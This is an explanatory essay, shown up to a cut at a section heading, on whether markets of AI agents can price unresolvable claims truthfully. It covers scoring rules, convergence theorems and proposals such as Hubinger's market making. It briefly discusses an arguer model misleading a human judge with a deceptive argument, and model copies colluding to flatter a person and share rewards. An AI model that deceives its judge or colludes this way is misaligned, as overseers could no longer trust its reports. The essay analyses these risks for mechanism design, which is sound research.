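# Reality markets: can AI agents price claims truthfully when nothing outside the market settles the bets?

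## What is a reality market, and what would it mean for one to converge?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on an event. A contract might pay $1 if a candidate wins an election and nothing if the candidate loses. If it trades at 60 cents, people commonly read the price as a 60% chance of a win, because anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, and anyone who thinks it is lower, by selling. A reality market applies the same idea to claims of any kind. AI agents trade contracts on whether a claim is true, and readers take the price as a measure of the claim's credibility.

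"Reality market" is not an established technical term. Researchers have worked on the idea under other names, such as "self-resolving prediction markets" and "evidence markets". *How Markets Price Reality*, by Goodell Ugalde, uses similar wording but is about ordinary prediction markets and their effects on public debate. Tarek Mansour, who runs the American exchange Kalshi, advertises prediction markets as "quintessential truth machines", according to the magazine Asterisk (2026). That description raises few problems for sports bets, which make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, because the final score settles them no matter what the bettors believed. It is much less clear what would make a market a truth machine for a claim that no outside result settles.

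*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons between language models as its main example, such as the claim that model A answers questions about tenancy law more accurately than model B, because new models appear faster than anyone can build good tests for them. Several AI agents trade a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, at a price between $0 and $1. The eventual decision about whether the contract pays is called the resolution, and whoever or whatever makes it is called the oracle. On Kalshi, the oracle is a team of employees who check sources that the exchange names in advance, such as official statistics and league results.

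*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) distinguishes resolving a claim from forecasting it. A forecaster reasons about how likely something is, while an oracle has to establish whether it happened, given the evidence and the market's written criteria. An oracle may have an anchor, which is anything that ties the payouts to the facts independently of what the traders say. League results, proofs, measurements and audits (direct checks of a claim against the facts) are all anchors, but a vote among the traders is not.

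### Claims with an outcome and claims without one

Some claims, such as who will win an election or a football match, resolve publicly on a known date whether or not a market exists. Nearly all the evidence that prediction markets work comes from such claims.

Other claims have an answer that someone could pay to find out. A law firm could write two thousand new tenancy questions, put them to both models and have its lawyers mark the replies. A social network could assign a fact-checker to a single disputed post for a day, though hardly to every post. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes cases like these, where decisions rest on a best guess because the truth is out of reach or prohibitively expensive.

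Some claims can never be settled by any check. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the extinction of the human race as an example of an outcome that nobody can measure. Other examples come from logic. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) calls "Bob will die" verifiable, because if it is true the world will one day show it, and "Bob is immortal" falsifiable, because if it is false the world will one day show that. But a claim that there exists some x with a certain relation to every y can be neither, and partial checks may mislead about it forever. For example, "some whole number is at least as large as every whole number" is true among the numbers up to any limit, but false among all whole numbers. A market could pay out when somebody produces a proof, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh observe that its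 price would then estimate the chance that someone will prove the claim, not the chance that the claim is true.

Whether a claim can be settled depends largely on its wording. Someone could settle "Model A scores higher than model B on these two thousand questions" by paying to run both models on them. But "Model A is the better lawyer" may have no answer until people agree on what a good lawyer does, and that agreement is a judgement that testing can't provide.

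### Paying an agent for its honest probability

Suppose the agents all start with a probability of 0.5 that the claim about models A and B is true. This is their common prior. Each agent then runs its own small test of the two models, and the result is its private signal, which only that agent sees. Each signal points to the truth 80% of the time. The errors are independent given the truth, so one agent's misleading result doesn't make another's more likely.

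The probability that the claim is true and an agent's test favours it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The probability that the claim is false and the test still favours it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent who sees a favourable test should therefore believe the claim with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Each favourable signal multiplies the odds by four, and each unfavourable one divides them by four. Two favourable signals give odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, and two conflicting signals cancel out.

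Two agents' signals match if both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they match 68% of the time. An agent can be 80% confident of the claim but only 68% confident that the next agent saw the same signal. This gap matters when agents are paid for matching one another instead of the facts. Srinivasan and colleagues also assume a common prior and conditional independence for their mechanism. They add that researchers also require independence to guarantee honest trading in standard prediction markets, so the example does not unusually favor markets without an outcome.

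How should an operator pay such agents if it wants to learn their beliefs? An obvious scheme is to pay each agent, in dollars, the probability that it gave to whatever turned out to be the case. This fails. An agent that believes 0.8 and reports 0.8 expects 68 cents, and if it reports complete certainty it expects 80 cents, so it exaggerates. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which an agent expects most by reporting the probability it believes. The logarithmic rule is the best known of them here. It pays

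a + b × ln(r),

where r is the probability that the agent gave to the actual outcome, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants, with b positive. An agent that believes p and reports r expects a + b × [p ln(r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)]. The slope of this expression with respect to r is b × [p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)], which is zero only at r = p, and that point is the maximum.

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) turns this rule for one expert into a market for many. The market price is the current probability, and anyone may change it if they agree to pay the old probability's score and receive the new one's. A trader who moves the price therefore earns b × ln(new price/old price) if the claim is true, and b × ln((1 − new price)/(1 − old price)) if it is false.

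The same arrangement can run as an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price at which it will buy or sell. If traders hold y contracts on "true" and n contracts on "false", the program keeps a running total

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

charges each trader the change in C, and quotes e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)) as the price of "true".

Set b to 100 and open the market at 0.5. An agent with a favourable signal pushes the price up to 0.8. To do so it buys about 138.6 contracts for $91.6 in all, at prices that climb from 50 to 80 cents as it buys. If the claim is true, the contracts pay $138.6 and the agent gains 47.0. If the claim is false, it loses the 91.6. By its own lights it expects 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 = 19.3. It would expect less from any other price, as the neighbouring values show:

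| Agent moves the price from 0.5 to | Result if the claim is true | Result if the claim is false | Expected gain at a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +33.6 | −51.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | +47.0 | −91.6 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 | +58.8 | −160.9 | 14.8 |

The constant b sets the market's liquidity. If b is 10, every figure in the table shrinks to a tenth, and a small purchase moves the price a lot. If b is very large, even heavy trading barely moves the price. Chen and Pennock regard choosing b as more art than science.

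The operator funds the winnings. Each trader pays the previous trader's score, so the operator owes only the difference between the final score and the opening score. In a two-sided market that opens at 0.5, its loss is at most b × ln 2, here 69.3, however many agents trade. Without this subsidy, one trader's gain would be another's loss, and perfectly rational traders would refuse to trade because each would suspect that a willing partner knows something it doesn't.

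The guarantee of honesty covers only an agent that trades once and cares only about its expected winnings. An agent that expects to trade again might push the price the wrong way, let others follow, and then profit from correcting the price.

### Three senses of "converge"

Convergence in such a market may simply mean that prices stop moving. Hanson describes this as the point at which nobody wants to change the estimate further, at least until new information arrives. In a stronger sense, called information pooling, the price comes to reflect everything the traders jointly know, which in the example means a price of 0.94 after two favourable signals. In the strongest sense, the price of a true claim approaches 1 and the price of a false one approaches 0.

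A market can easily converge in the weakest sense without converging in the others. Suppose two agents both hold favourable signals, and neither treats the price as evidence. The first moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8. The second also believes 0.8, so it does not trade. The price stops moving, but it reflects only one of the two signals. It would stay at 0.8 even if the claim were false and both signals were misleading. *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (2013) formally models prices as a group's belief and assumes agents like these, who do not change their minds in response to prices. If the second agent did treat the price as evidence, it would infer that the first had a favourable signal, combine that with its own, and move the price to 0.94.

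Better reasoning does not always help. The claim might instead be "exactly one of these two servers contains malware", where each server is infected with probability one half, independently of the other. One agent inspects the first server and another inspects the second. Whatever each agent finds, its belief in the claim stays at 0.5, because the other server is equally likely to be infected or clean. Neither has a reason to trade, and neither learns anything from the other's inaction. The price stays at 0.5, even though the two agents' combined findings would determine the answer with certainty.

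A price can also pool all the agents' information and still favour the wrong answer. This can't happen in the markets Galanis (2026) ran in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, because the private signals of the three AI agents jointly determine the answer, so a price that pools them all must end at the correct value of 0 or 1. In the tenancy-law example, the signals don't settle the answer. When two agents hold favourable signals, the price correctly rises to 0.94, but the claim is false in one of every seventeen such cases. Adding agents quickly reduces this error, and with twenty-five independent signals the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand times.

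All of that improvement comes from the agents having independent test results. If all twenty-five had read the same result, the market could pool their information perfectly and still favor the wrong answer one time in five. This is a realistic worry with AI agents. Kota had three language models resolve 1,189 Kalshi questions from the same retrieved documents and found that their errors were correlated at 0.53 to 0.69. The best way of combining their answers got 83.43% of the questions right, against 82.42% for the best single model. Those models were acting as oracles, but traders that run on the same models would plausibly share the same mistakes.

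Every payment described so far depends on something announcing "true" or "false" at the end, and the logarithmic rule rewards an agent for predicting that announcement, whether or not it is correct. Hossain and colleagues therefore distinguish a trader's belief about the underlying event from its belief about how the market will resolve. The two beliefs coincide for an election but may differ for the claim about models A and B.

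Suppose the operator has no outcome to announce and appoints a second group of AI agents as the oracle. Traders then do best by pricing whatever those agents will decide, even if it is a misconception the agents share. Someone must check whether the oracle agents were right, and if a third group of agents does the checking, its judgments are open to the same doubt. The regress also appears in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay on AI tools for finding out what is true, as the problem of ensuring that subtle errors in the first AI judges shrink instead of compounding as later systems build on them. Kota could measure how reliable AI oracles were only because Kalshi's staff had already settled all 1,189 questions. An operator whose claims have never had an outcome has no such answers to compare against.

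## Who has proposed markets in claims, and what settles the bets?

People have proposed markets in claims since at least 1990, and each has had to decide what the contracts should pay when no outcome becomes known on its own. Most appoint a judge, such as a panel of experts, a person who has read the traders' arguments, or the company that runs the market. Whether the market has an anchor depends on what the judge can check without relying on the traders.

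### Bets on scientific questions

Hanson (1990) complained in *Could Gambling Save Science* that universities reward researchers more for telling a good story than for being right. He proposed a market in "idea futures", where anyone could bet on a disputed scientific question, and the press and policymakers would treat the price as the current consensus.

A bank creates the contracts by selling a trader two coupons for $10, one worth $10 if the claim is true and the other worth $10 if it is false. The bank runs no risk, because the two coupons together always pay $10. The trader keeps the coupon it believes in and sells the other. A judging organisation agrees beforehand to give a verdict, which may be a percentage, if the traders still need one. If the judges find the claim 98% valid, the "true" coupon pays $9.80.

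The traders pay for the judging. On the judging date, the banks cut the value of every coupon by up to an agreed percentage and give the money to the judges, so traders have a reason to sell beforehand. Hanson likens selling early to settling out of court.

Small markets can't afford a judge this way. If two people have bet $10 on the weather and the fee may not exceed 10%, the market can raise only $1, and a meteorologist might charge $5. The solution in idea futures is an "audit lottery", in which the market gambles its whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If it loses, every coupon becomes worthless and no judge is needed. If it wins, every coupon is worth five times as much, and 10% of the $50 pays the meteorologist. At fair odds the gamble leaves a coupon's expected value unchanged, so a trader who cares only about expected winnings should price the claim as if the judge were certain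 to rule. Real traders dislike risk, though, which limits how long the odds can be. Hanson points out that most people value a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion dollars less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand dollars.

The judges get an incentive too. A second group, working much later or for a much larger fee, can judge the same question in an "appeals" market. After the first verdict, the market's organisers spend part of the first judges' fee on coupons that pay if the appeal upholds their verdict, and give those coupons to the judges. The judges can sell them at once, but only at a loss if other people doubt the verdict. The second group also needs to be trustworthy.

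Hanson uses continental drift to illustrate how a market could handle questions that take decades to settle. Alfred Wegener published his theory in 1915, and most geologists did not take it seriously until the 1960s. Hanson imagines Wegener opening a market for an official body of geologists to judge in a century, and offering to bet at odds that imply at least a 20% chance that he is right. His opponents would have had to accept that estimate or spend money to push the price down. As the evidence accumulated, the price would have risen, and Wegener or his children could have sold at a profit before the verdict, just as a fifty-year-old who buys a forty-year bond can sell it before it matures.

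But a trader who sells before the verdict earns only what later buyers will pay, and so has to persuade them. In another of the paper's scenarios, a laboratory spends $300,000 to find out whether the neutrino's mass exceeds a certain value. The market price implies a 4% chance that it does, and the laboratory's result implies at most 0.1%. The laboratory quietly bets against a high mass, publishes, argues its case for a few months, and sells once the price has fallen to 0.7%, for a gain of $400,000. If it had failed to convince anyone, it would have had to sell at a loss or keep its bets for the long term. Hanson concedes that on questions that take a very long time to settle, someone might push the price the wrong way and hold it there, hoping that better-informed traders would give up first. He suggests using conditional bets to connect such questions to smaller ones that research can answer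 sooner.

All of this depends on the final judges being right. The paper argues that opinions on most factual questions converge as evidence comes in, so most people should accept the verdict of a diverse and independent group that has studied the question for long enough. It leaves open whether this settled opinion is true, and it predicts difficulty with religion, morals and the nature of consciousness. In the neutrino case, the judges could consult measurements by people with no stake in the market. Where no measurement bears on the question, they would have only arguments, many of them from people who had bet on the answer.

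### A forecast of what a person will finally think

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a method of training AI models called "AI safety via market making". It replaces the distant panel with one person who reads arguments and gives an opinion. One model, the forecaster, acts as the market maker and predicts what probability the person will give the claim after reading all the arguments. A second model, the arguer, acts as the trader and gets a larger reward the further its arguments move that prediction.

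Suppose the claim is that a bridge design is safe. The forecaster has seen only the claim and predicts that the person will end up at 0.7. The arguer points out a weak joint. The forecaster expects this to worry the person and drops its prediction to 0.4, which earns the arguer 0.3. The arguer then looks for whatever would move the new prediction most, in either direction, and finds a load test that the joint passed. This continues until nothing the arguer can offer would move the prediction much. The person then reads the whole exchange and settles on, say, 0.6.

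Training now adjusts the forecaster so that all its predictions, including the first, would have been closer to 0.6. After training on many claims, the forecaster learns to account for arguments before they are made. Training has succeeded when the first prediction matches the opinion the person would eventually reach, so that no argument changes it. Users could then ask for the first prediction and skip the arguments.

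The person's final opinion settles the bet, but it ties the bet to the truth only to the extent that the person can check what the arguer says. One reader of the proposal thought the person couldn't check very much. For example, if the question is the sum of a long list of numbers and the person can add only two at a time, they could be sure of the total only after an exchange about as long as the list.

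Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the forecaster's own predictions as evidence. The person would accept only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number in it is that number.
- The forecaster predicts one sum for the first half of the list and another for the second half, and those two numbers add up to this total.

For example, suppose the list is 3, 8, 5, 2 and the forecaster predicts a total of 20. The arguer points out that the forecaster itself predicts 11 for the first half and 7 for the second. The person adds these, gets 18, and changes their mind, so the arguer earns a reward. The forecaster can prevent this only by predicting 18. If it had predicted 12 for the first half, the arguer could have cited its predictions for the single numbers 3 and 8. If it had misreported a single number, the person could have checked it against the list.

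The general argument is a proof by induction. The base case is a single number, which the person can check by looking, so a forecaster that no argument can exploit must be right about it. If the forecaster is right about the sums of all lists shorter than a given length, it must also be right about lists of that length, because otherwise the arguer could profit by citing the correct sums of the two halves. The forecaster is therefore right about lists of any length, even though the person never adds more than two numbers.

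Without a base case, the same method can support nonsense. The reader gave the example of a forecaster that believes both "8 − 5 = 2" and "2 + 5 = 8". The arguer can justify each claim by citing the other, and if the sums were too long to check directly, the person would find only that the two agree. Hubinger thought that, at least in theory, the person could insist on arguments that always lead down to simpler claims, for any claim that a computer could in principle work out. The reader doubted that anyone could do this in practice, because outside arithmetic it is often unclear which of two claims is simpler. A total is plainly harder to work out than either of its halves, but it is hard to say which simpler claims an argument for "model A is the better lawyer" should lead down to.

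Another objection was that the most convincing argument may be wrong. For example, the arguer might tell the person that it picked two of a hundred numbers at random and got 20 and 30, so the total must be around 2,500, when it actually picked two of the largest numbers and the total is around 1,000. If this shifts the person's belief even slightly, the arguer has a reason to say it. Hubinger answered that being fooled for a while does no lasting harm if some other argument would correct the person. The arguer would profit from giving that argument next, and the forecaster would learn to disregard the trick. He also hoped that letting the person cross-examine the arguer would deter such arguments.

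His reply works only if the correction exists and fits into the exchange, and the reader offered a case where it wouldn't fit. A person has to estimate how many of a large number of coins landed heads, and counts each unseen coin as half a head. Each coin the arguer reveals then moves the estimate up or down by half a head. If the exchange ends long before all the coins are visible, the arguer can keep earning by revealing coins at random, though it would earn nothing from a forecaster that settled on the true number at once. The reader allowed that a person with a cleverer way of estimating could avoid this. So the method depends a good deal on how well the person judges, and the operator of a reality market is short of people who judge well.

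In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues built a version without the person. One language model plays the market maker and states a claim, its reasons and a probability. A second copy of the same model plays the trader and writes the argument that it thinks will shift this probability most. The market maker reads the argument and gives a new probability. The exchange stops after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of one another. This is a loose test of convergence, because probabilities of 0.42, 0.55 and 0.61 would pass it even though the market maker has gone from thinking the claim probably false to thinking it probably true.

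The experiment covered sixteen models from 2024 and 2025 and five sets of questions with known answers, one on common misconceptions, one on common sense and three on moral judgements. The researchers compared the accuracy of the market maker's last answer with that of its first. Models from the Qwen3 family gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the question set. Models from the GPT family gained 1 to 3 points on four of the sets and lost 1 on the fifth. The Llama models gained 5 points on misconceptions and about 1 on three other sets, and lost nearly 1 on the last. Results for individual models varied far more. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 20 points on questions about justice, while both of OpenAI's openly available models did worse after trading on four of the sets.

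The prices were compared with an answer key only after trading ended, and the key did not determine anyone's payoff. For the moral questions, the key recorded what people had judged to be right. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the trader from the effect of thinking again, because the market maker was never given up to nine further attempts without a trader arguing against it. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than in debates, where models argue for opposing answers, though debate improved more on its own starting point in some configurations. They acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides, and that a trader with a reason to move the price as far as possible may argue deceptively. The results show that models often correct themselves under questioning when somebody else already knows the answer, but they provide little evidence of where a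 price would settle when nobody knows it.

### Buying information about information

A person who judges every argument well can still go wrong if nobody offers the argument that matters. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, try to make supplying such arguments profitable. People in their market trade information for use in some decision. The decision can be whether to believe a web page, which brings the scheme close to a market in claims.

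Information is hard to sell because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. An earlier design called the Information Bazaar gets around this by having a language model read everything on offer, decide what to buy, and pass on to the buyer only what it has bought.

Inspection isn't enough if the seller knows something else that bears on the goods. In an example from the paper, the buyer gives an event a 10% chance. One fact raises this to 40%. A second fact puts the first in context and brings the probability back down to 20%. If the buyer's forecast earns the logarithmic score, the buyer who has read only the first fact expects it to improve the score by

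0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31.

Given both facts, the expected improvement is only 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.04, so a seller who knows both does better by withholding the second.

The remedy is to let the inspecting model request further information from the market before it buys the first fact, to help it decide whether that fact is worth buying. Another seller can then offer the second fact as a fact-check of the first. The model can repeat this for the fact-check, and so on down to a depth fixed in advance. It makes the deepest purchase first, then works back up to the original decision.

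The model also has to keep the information it buys while deciding on other purchases. Suppose someone is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice, and the market offers the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. While deciding whether to buy the fact about legumes, the model learns that boiling removes the toxin. If it uses this only to judge that purchase and then discards it, the buyer ends up eating rice, when boiled legumes would have been better.

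Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer that hasn't yet seen what the market will offer expects to do at least as well under this procedure as under any other that requires it to pay for the information it uses. The proof assumes that the buyer is an ideal reasoner that shares its prior with everyone else and updates correctly on whatever it reads. The procedure doesn't guarantee the best decision given everything the sellers know, because the buyer's decision won't reflect facts that nobody offers or that cost too much.

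The paper's second mechanism, for training AI models, extends Hubinger's proposal beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of one model speak in turn, and each is rewarded for how much its contribution improved a person's decision, as the person estimates after hearing all of them. More copies must always be able to join, because a fixed group could agree to flatter the person and share the rewards, but a newcomer could always profit by exposing them. The paper proves that in equilibrium the first copy makes a contribution that no later copy can profitably overturn, and the others then add nothing. Among all such contributions, the first copy picks the one that looks most valuable to the person before any other copy speaks.

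The contribution that survives may not be the best one. Suppose the right advice is to switch from option 0 to option 1, but a cheap rebuttal makes that advice look wrong, and answering the rebuttal costs 100. The first copy predicts this and never gives the advice, so the person stays with the worse option. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss can never exceed some measure of the cost of defending the right answer, but they have not done so yet. They have built a working server for the information market, but the paper doesn't test whether its buyers end up believing more true things.

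In both mechanisms, the payment is based on the judge's own valuation after inspection. More facts can improve that valuation, but if the judge has misread them all, no later event corrects it.

### Bets on everything, and bets on the past

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has sketched a market with far more traders. A language model would read everything he writes, place hundreds of tiny bets on his behalf, and revise them as his views changed. Other people's models would do the same for them, and still other models would trade on the news. He hopes this would create busy markets, at almost no cost, on every question about the future that people care about.

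Ball's questions are about the future, so he leaves events to settle the bets. But he also complains that the subjects he cares about are hard to turn into bets. Someone once asked him to bet on whether SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, would lower Meta's share price. That bet has a clear outcome, but it has little to do with his reasons for opposing the bill. Cheap traders would fix the shortage of trading, but a claim like "SB 1047 is a bad law" would still have no outcome that could settle a bet.

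Randall (2026), in *Prediction markets get a new twist*, describes Verifact Markets, which opened to the public in autumn 2026 and takes bets on disputed facts about the past, such as whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Traders buy "True" or "False" contracts and can submit evidence, which the company screens. The company resolves a market once it is more than 90% confident of either answer. If it never reaches that confidence, the contracts pay out at the last trading price that the company trusts. Traders can't appeal, and evidence that appears later doesn't reopen a market.

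Verifact Markets says in *A market where people can trade and submit evidence* that its own team resolves the markets, with help from technology and a patent-pending system that combines evidence with "market incentives". Randall reports that the system draws on signals from trading. This could make the verdicts less independent of the market. If heavy buying of "True" makes the company more confident that a claim is true, those buyers help produce the verdict that pays them.

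Under the fallback, payouts do not depend on whether the claim is true. A trader who buys "True" at 60 cents and sees the market expire at 70 cents makes 10 cents, even though nobody has checked the claim. On claims that look unlikely to resolve, traders can therefore profit by guessing what others will pay near the end. Researchers have used more careful designs than this one to study whether a market can pay out on its own price and still reward honesty.

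Factland, a similar service that Fortune (2024) described, has a jury decide. Users receive free tokens, stake them on either side of a claim and post evidence. Once the stakes are large enough, the service summons jurors. The company therefore doesn't decide the verdict, but the jurors still need some way to find out what happened.

The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who trades | On what | What settles the bet | Anchor |
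|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's idea futures | Anyone | Scientific questions | A panel's percentage verdict, perhaps decades later | Evidence that the panel can examine for itself |
| Hubinger's market making | A forecasting model and an arguing model | A person's final opinion of a claim | The person, after reading the arguments | The steps that the person can check unaided |
| The system of Gho and colleagues | Two copies of one language model | The market maker's own probability | Nothing: trading stops when the probability steadies or after ten judgements | None during trading; an answer key scores the result afterwards |
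| Recursive information markets (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh) | Sellers of information and the models that buy it | Facts, and facts about those facts | The buyer's valuation after inspection | Only what the buyer can verify |
| Ball's sketch | Language models betting for people | Questions about the future | Events | The outcome, where the question has one |
| Verifact | People | Disputed facts about the past | The company's finding, or else the last trusted price | Evidence that the company checks; none if the price settles the bet |
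| Factland | People with free tokens | Disputed public claims | A jury | Evidence that the jurors can check |

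## When does a market with a revealed outcome arrive at the truth?

When an outcome eventually settles every bet, a market price can become more accurate in two ways. Traders can learn from one another's trades and revise their beliefs. Or they can keep their beliefs while money moves from bad predictors to good ones, which gives the good ones more influence over the price. Theorists have worked out fairly exactly when each of these works, but human markets fall well short of the theory.

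### Agreeing by exchanging estimates

The theory begins with a 1976 result by Robert Aumann about people who talk instead of trading. He proved that if two rational agents have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the agents have different private evidence (recounted in *Designing Informative Securities*, Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012). Common knowledge means that each agent knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

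To see why, suppose it were common knowledge that one agent assigns an event probability 0.7 and the other assigns it 0.4. The first agent would then assign 0.7 whatever private evidence it had received, among all the evidence consistent with the public information. Its average probability over all that evidence would therefore be 0.7, and that average is the probability of the event given only the public information. The same reasoning for the second agent gives 0.4. But two agents with the same prior can't get different probabilities from the same public information.

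Agents don't usually start out knowing each other's estimates. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed how two agents could reach agreement by announcing their estimates in turn, each taking account of what the other has just announced. Suppose exactly one of a machine's nine parts has failed, each is equally likely to have failed, and the claim is that the faulty part is part 3 or part 4. Agent A's test shows whether the fault lies in parts 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Agent B's test shows whether it lies in parts 1–4, parts 5–8 or part 9. The faulty part is part 1.

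A knows that the fault is in parts 1–3, so it announces 1/3. B knows that the fault is in parts 1–4, and A's announcement doesn't narrow this down, so B announces 1/2. A learns from this that B's test pointed to parts 1–4, but A already knew the fault was in parts 1–3, so it announces 1/3 again. B can now rule out part 4, because if that part had failed, A would have become certain of the claim and announced 1. B therefore announces 1/3 too.

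The two now agree on 1/3, the same answer they would have reached by showing each other their test results, even though the claim is false.

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, points out that a market run on a scoring rule works the same way if each agent trades as though it could not trade again. Each agent then moves the price to its own probability, so the successive prices are the announcements.

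### Agreeing without learning anything

Agreement doesn't always bring the evidence out. Take again the claim that exactly one of two servers contains malware, where each server is infected with probability one half. In effect, each trader holds one random bit and the contract pays $1 if the bits differ:

| | Second server clean | Second server infected |
|---|---|---|
| **First server clean** | $0 | $1 |
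| **First server infected** | $1 | $0 |

Suppose a two-by-two table holds four equally likely cases, and a bet pays $1 in exactly one case in each row and each column. One trader knows the row and the other knows the column, so each values the bet at 50 cents and the price never moves. The traders agree from the start, but they would have to combine what they know to find the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis used an example with this structure.

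Ostrovsky calls contracts that can't get stuck in this way "separable". A contract is separable if, whatever prior the traders share, they can all agree on a value only when pooling their evidence would lead them to the same value. At any other price, at least one trader might have evidence that gives it a reason to trade. Whether a contract is separable depends on its terms and on what each trader can find out.

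Chen and colleagues prove that when traders consider only their next trade, prices are guaranteed to pool all the traders' evidence after finitely many rounds if and only if the contracts are separable. Ostrovsky proves a similar result for traders who plan ahead and might bluff. If the contract is separable, the price approaches the pooled value in every equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a pattern of trading in which no trader could gain by changing only their own strategy. If the contract is non-separable, there is at least one prior and one equilibrium in which the price doesn't approach that value.

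Ostrovsky's proof uses an imaginary observer who knows the traders' strategies, sees every price, and has no private evidence. A rational observer can't expect its beliefs to move in a predictable direction, and probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the observer's beliefs must eventually settle. Suppose they settle while two situations in which the contract pays different amounts both still look possible. Separability then ensures that some trader can expect a profit from correcting the price, and that this expected profit doesn't shrink towards zero as trading continues. A trader who wants to maximise its winnings would eventually take that profit, so the price can't stay wrong forever, though a trader may gain by misleading the others for a while.

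The profit in this argument comes from the outcome, because Ostrovsky assumes that the contract's true value becomes known after trading ends and determines what every trade earned. The date needn't be fixed. One of his models is mathematically equivalent to a market in which the truth has the same chance of being revealed after each round, and the proof works for any chance strictly between 0 and 1. If the truth could never be revealed, traders who corrected the price would earn nothing from the outcome.

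The other assumptions are demanding too. The traders share a prior, know what kinds of evidence the others might hold, and draw every inference correctly. In Ostrovsky's version, their combined evidence also determines the answer. Chen and colleagues drop that last assumption, and the price then settles at the best estimate the combined evidence allows, such as 0.94 after two favourable tests of models A and B.

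### How serious is the failing case?

The malware example may seem unusual because it depends on a prior of exactly one half. If each server is instead infected with probability 0.6, a trader who finds malware assigns the claim a probability of 0.4, and one who finds none assigns it 0.6. The first trade then reveals what the first trader found, and the second trader can move the price to 0 or 1.

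But a market that can work in principle can still give traders very little reason to make it work. Suppose each server is infected with probability 0.51, and a market using Hanson's logarithmic rule with b = 100 opens at 0.5. The first trader can move the price only to 0.49 or 0.51, for an expected gain of about 2 cents. The second trader can then work out the answer and gain about $69, so each would much rather trade second. Any small fee or random price fluctuation could stop the process.

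Adjusting the payouts slightly doesn't fix the problem either. Ostrovsky notes that any contract with payouts close to those of the failing example fails under some other prior. So an operator who doesn't know the traders' prior beliefs can't rule out failure.

Adding a contract can help a market arrive at the truth. In an example Chen and colleagues use, a political analyst in Washington knows whether winning the Iowa caucus would make a candidate win or lose the presidency, and a caucus-goer in Iowa knows who will win the caucus. Neither can improve on a price of 50 cents for "the candidate wins the presidency". If the market also offers a contract on the caucus, the caucus-goer trades it, and the analyst sees its price move and can then price the presidency correctly.

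A differently worded contract can also lead the market to the truth. Suppose the malware contract paid $1 for each infected server. A trader who finds malware would value it at $1.50, and one who finds none at 50 cents, so the first trade would reveal what the trader found. The final price would be $0, $1 or $2, and $1 would mean that exactly one server is infected. Ostrovsky shows that contracts whose value is a sum of the traders' separate pieces of evidence are always separable.

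This remedy requires the operator to know what kinds of evidence the traders hold. Otherwise, it can need an enormous number of contracts. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound for a market that must reveal a claim's probability no matter how the evidence is spread. The number of independent contracts must be at least one less than the number of situations that make the claim true or the number that make it false, whichever is smaller. For the claim that an odd number of ten servers are infected, that means at least 511 contracts. Even when the operator knows how the evidence is spread, no known algorithm can efficiently find the smallest sufficient set from a fixed menu of contracts in general.

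Another possible remedy is to let traders buy more evidence. In the malware case, the first trader might pay to inspect the second server as well. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) finds that as evidence gets cheaper, markets pool information for nearly all contracts. One exception is a contract that pays $1 in two of four situations and nothing in the other two. A market in such a contract can fail to pool information even when evidence is very cheap. The malware contract has this form, and a reality market would consist mainly of yes-or-no contracts.

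Traders may also be unable to name a single probability. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that even a market in separable contracts can fail to arrive at the truth if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike betting at unknown odds. A trader who puts the chance somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and judges each bet by its worst case, won't buy or sell at any price in that range. If the operator opens the market at 0.5, the price might then stay there. Their experiment with prediction markets confirmed that the opening price can matter. This is a problem for disputed claims, where imprecise beliefs are probably common.

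The earlier claim about models A and B does not have the malware problem, because a single favourable test is enough to make the claim more likely. The danger is greatest for claims where one piece of evidence is uninformative without another.

### Learning through wealth

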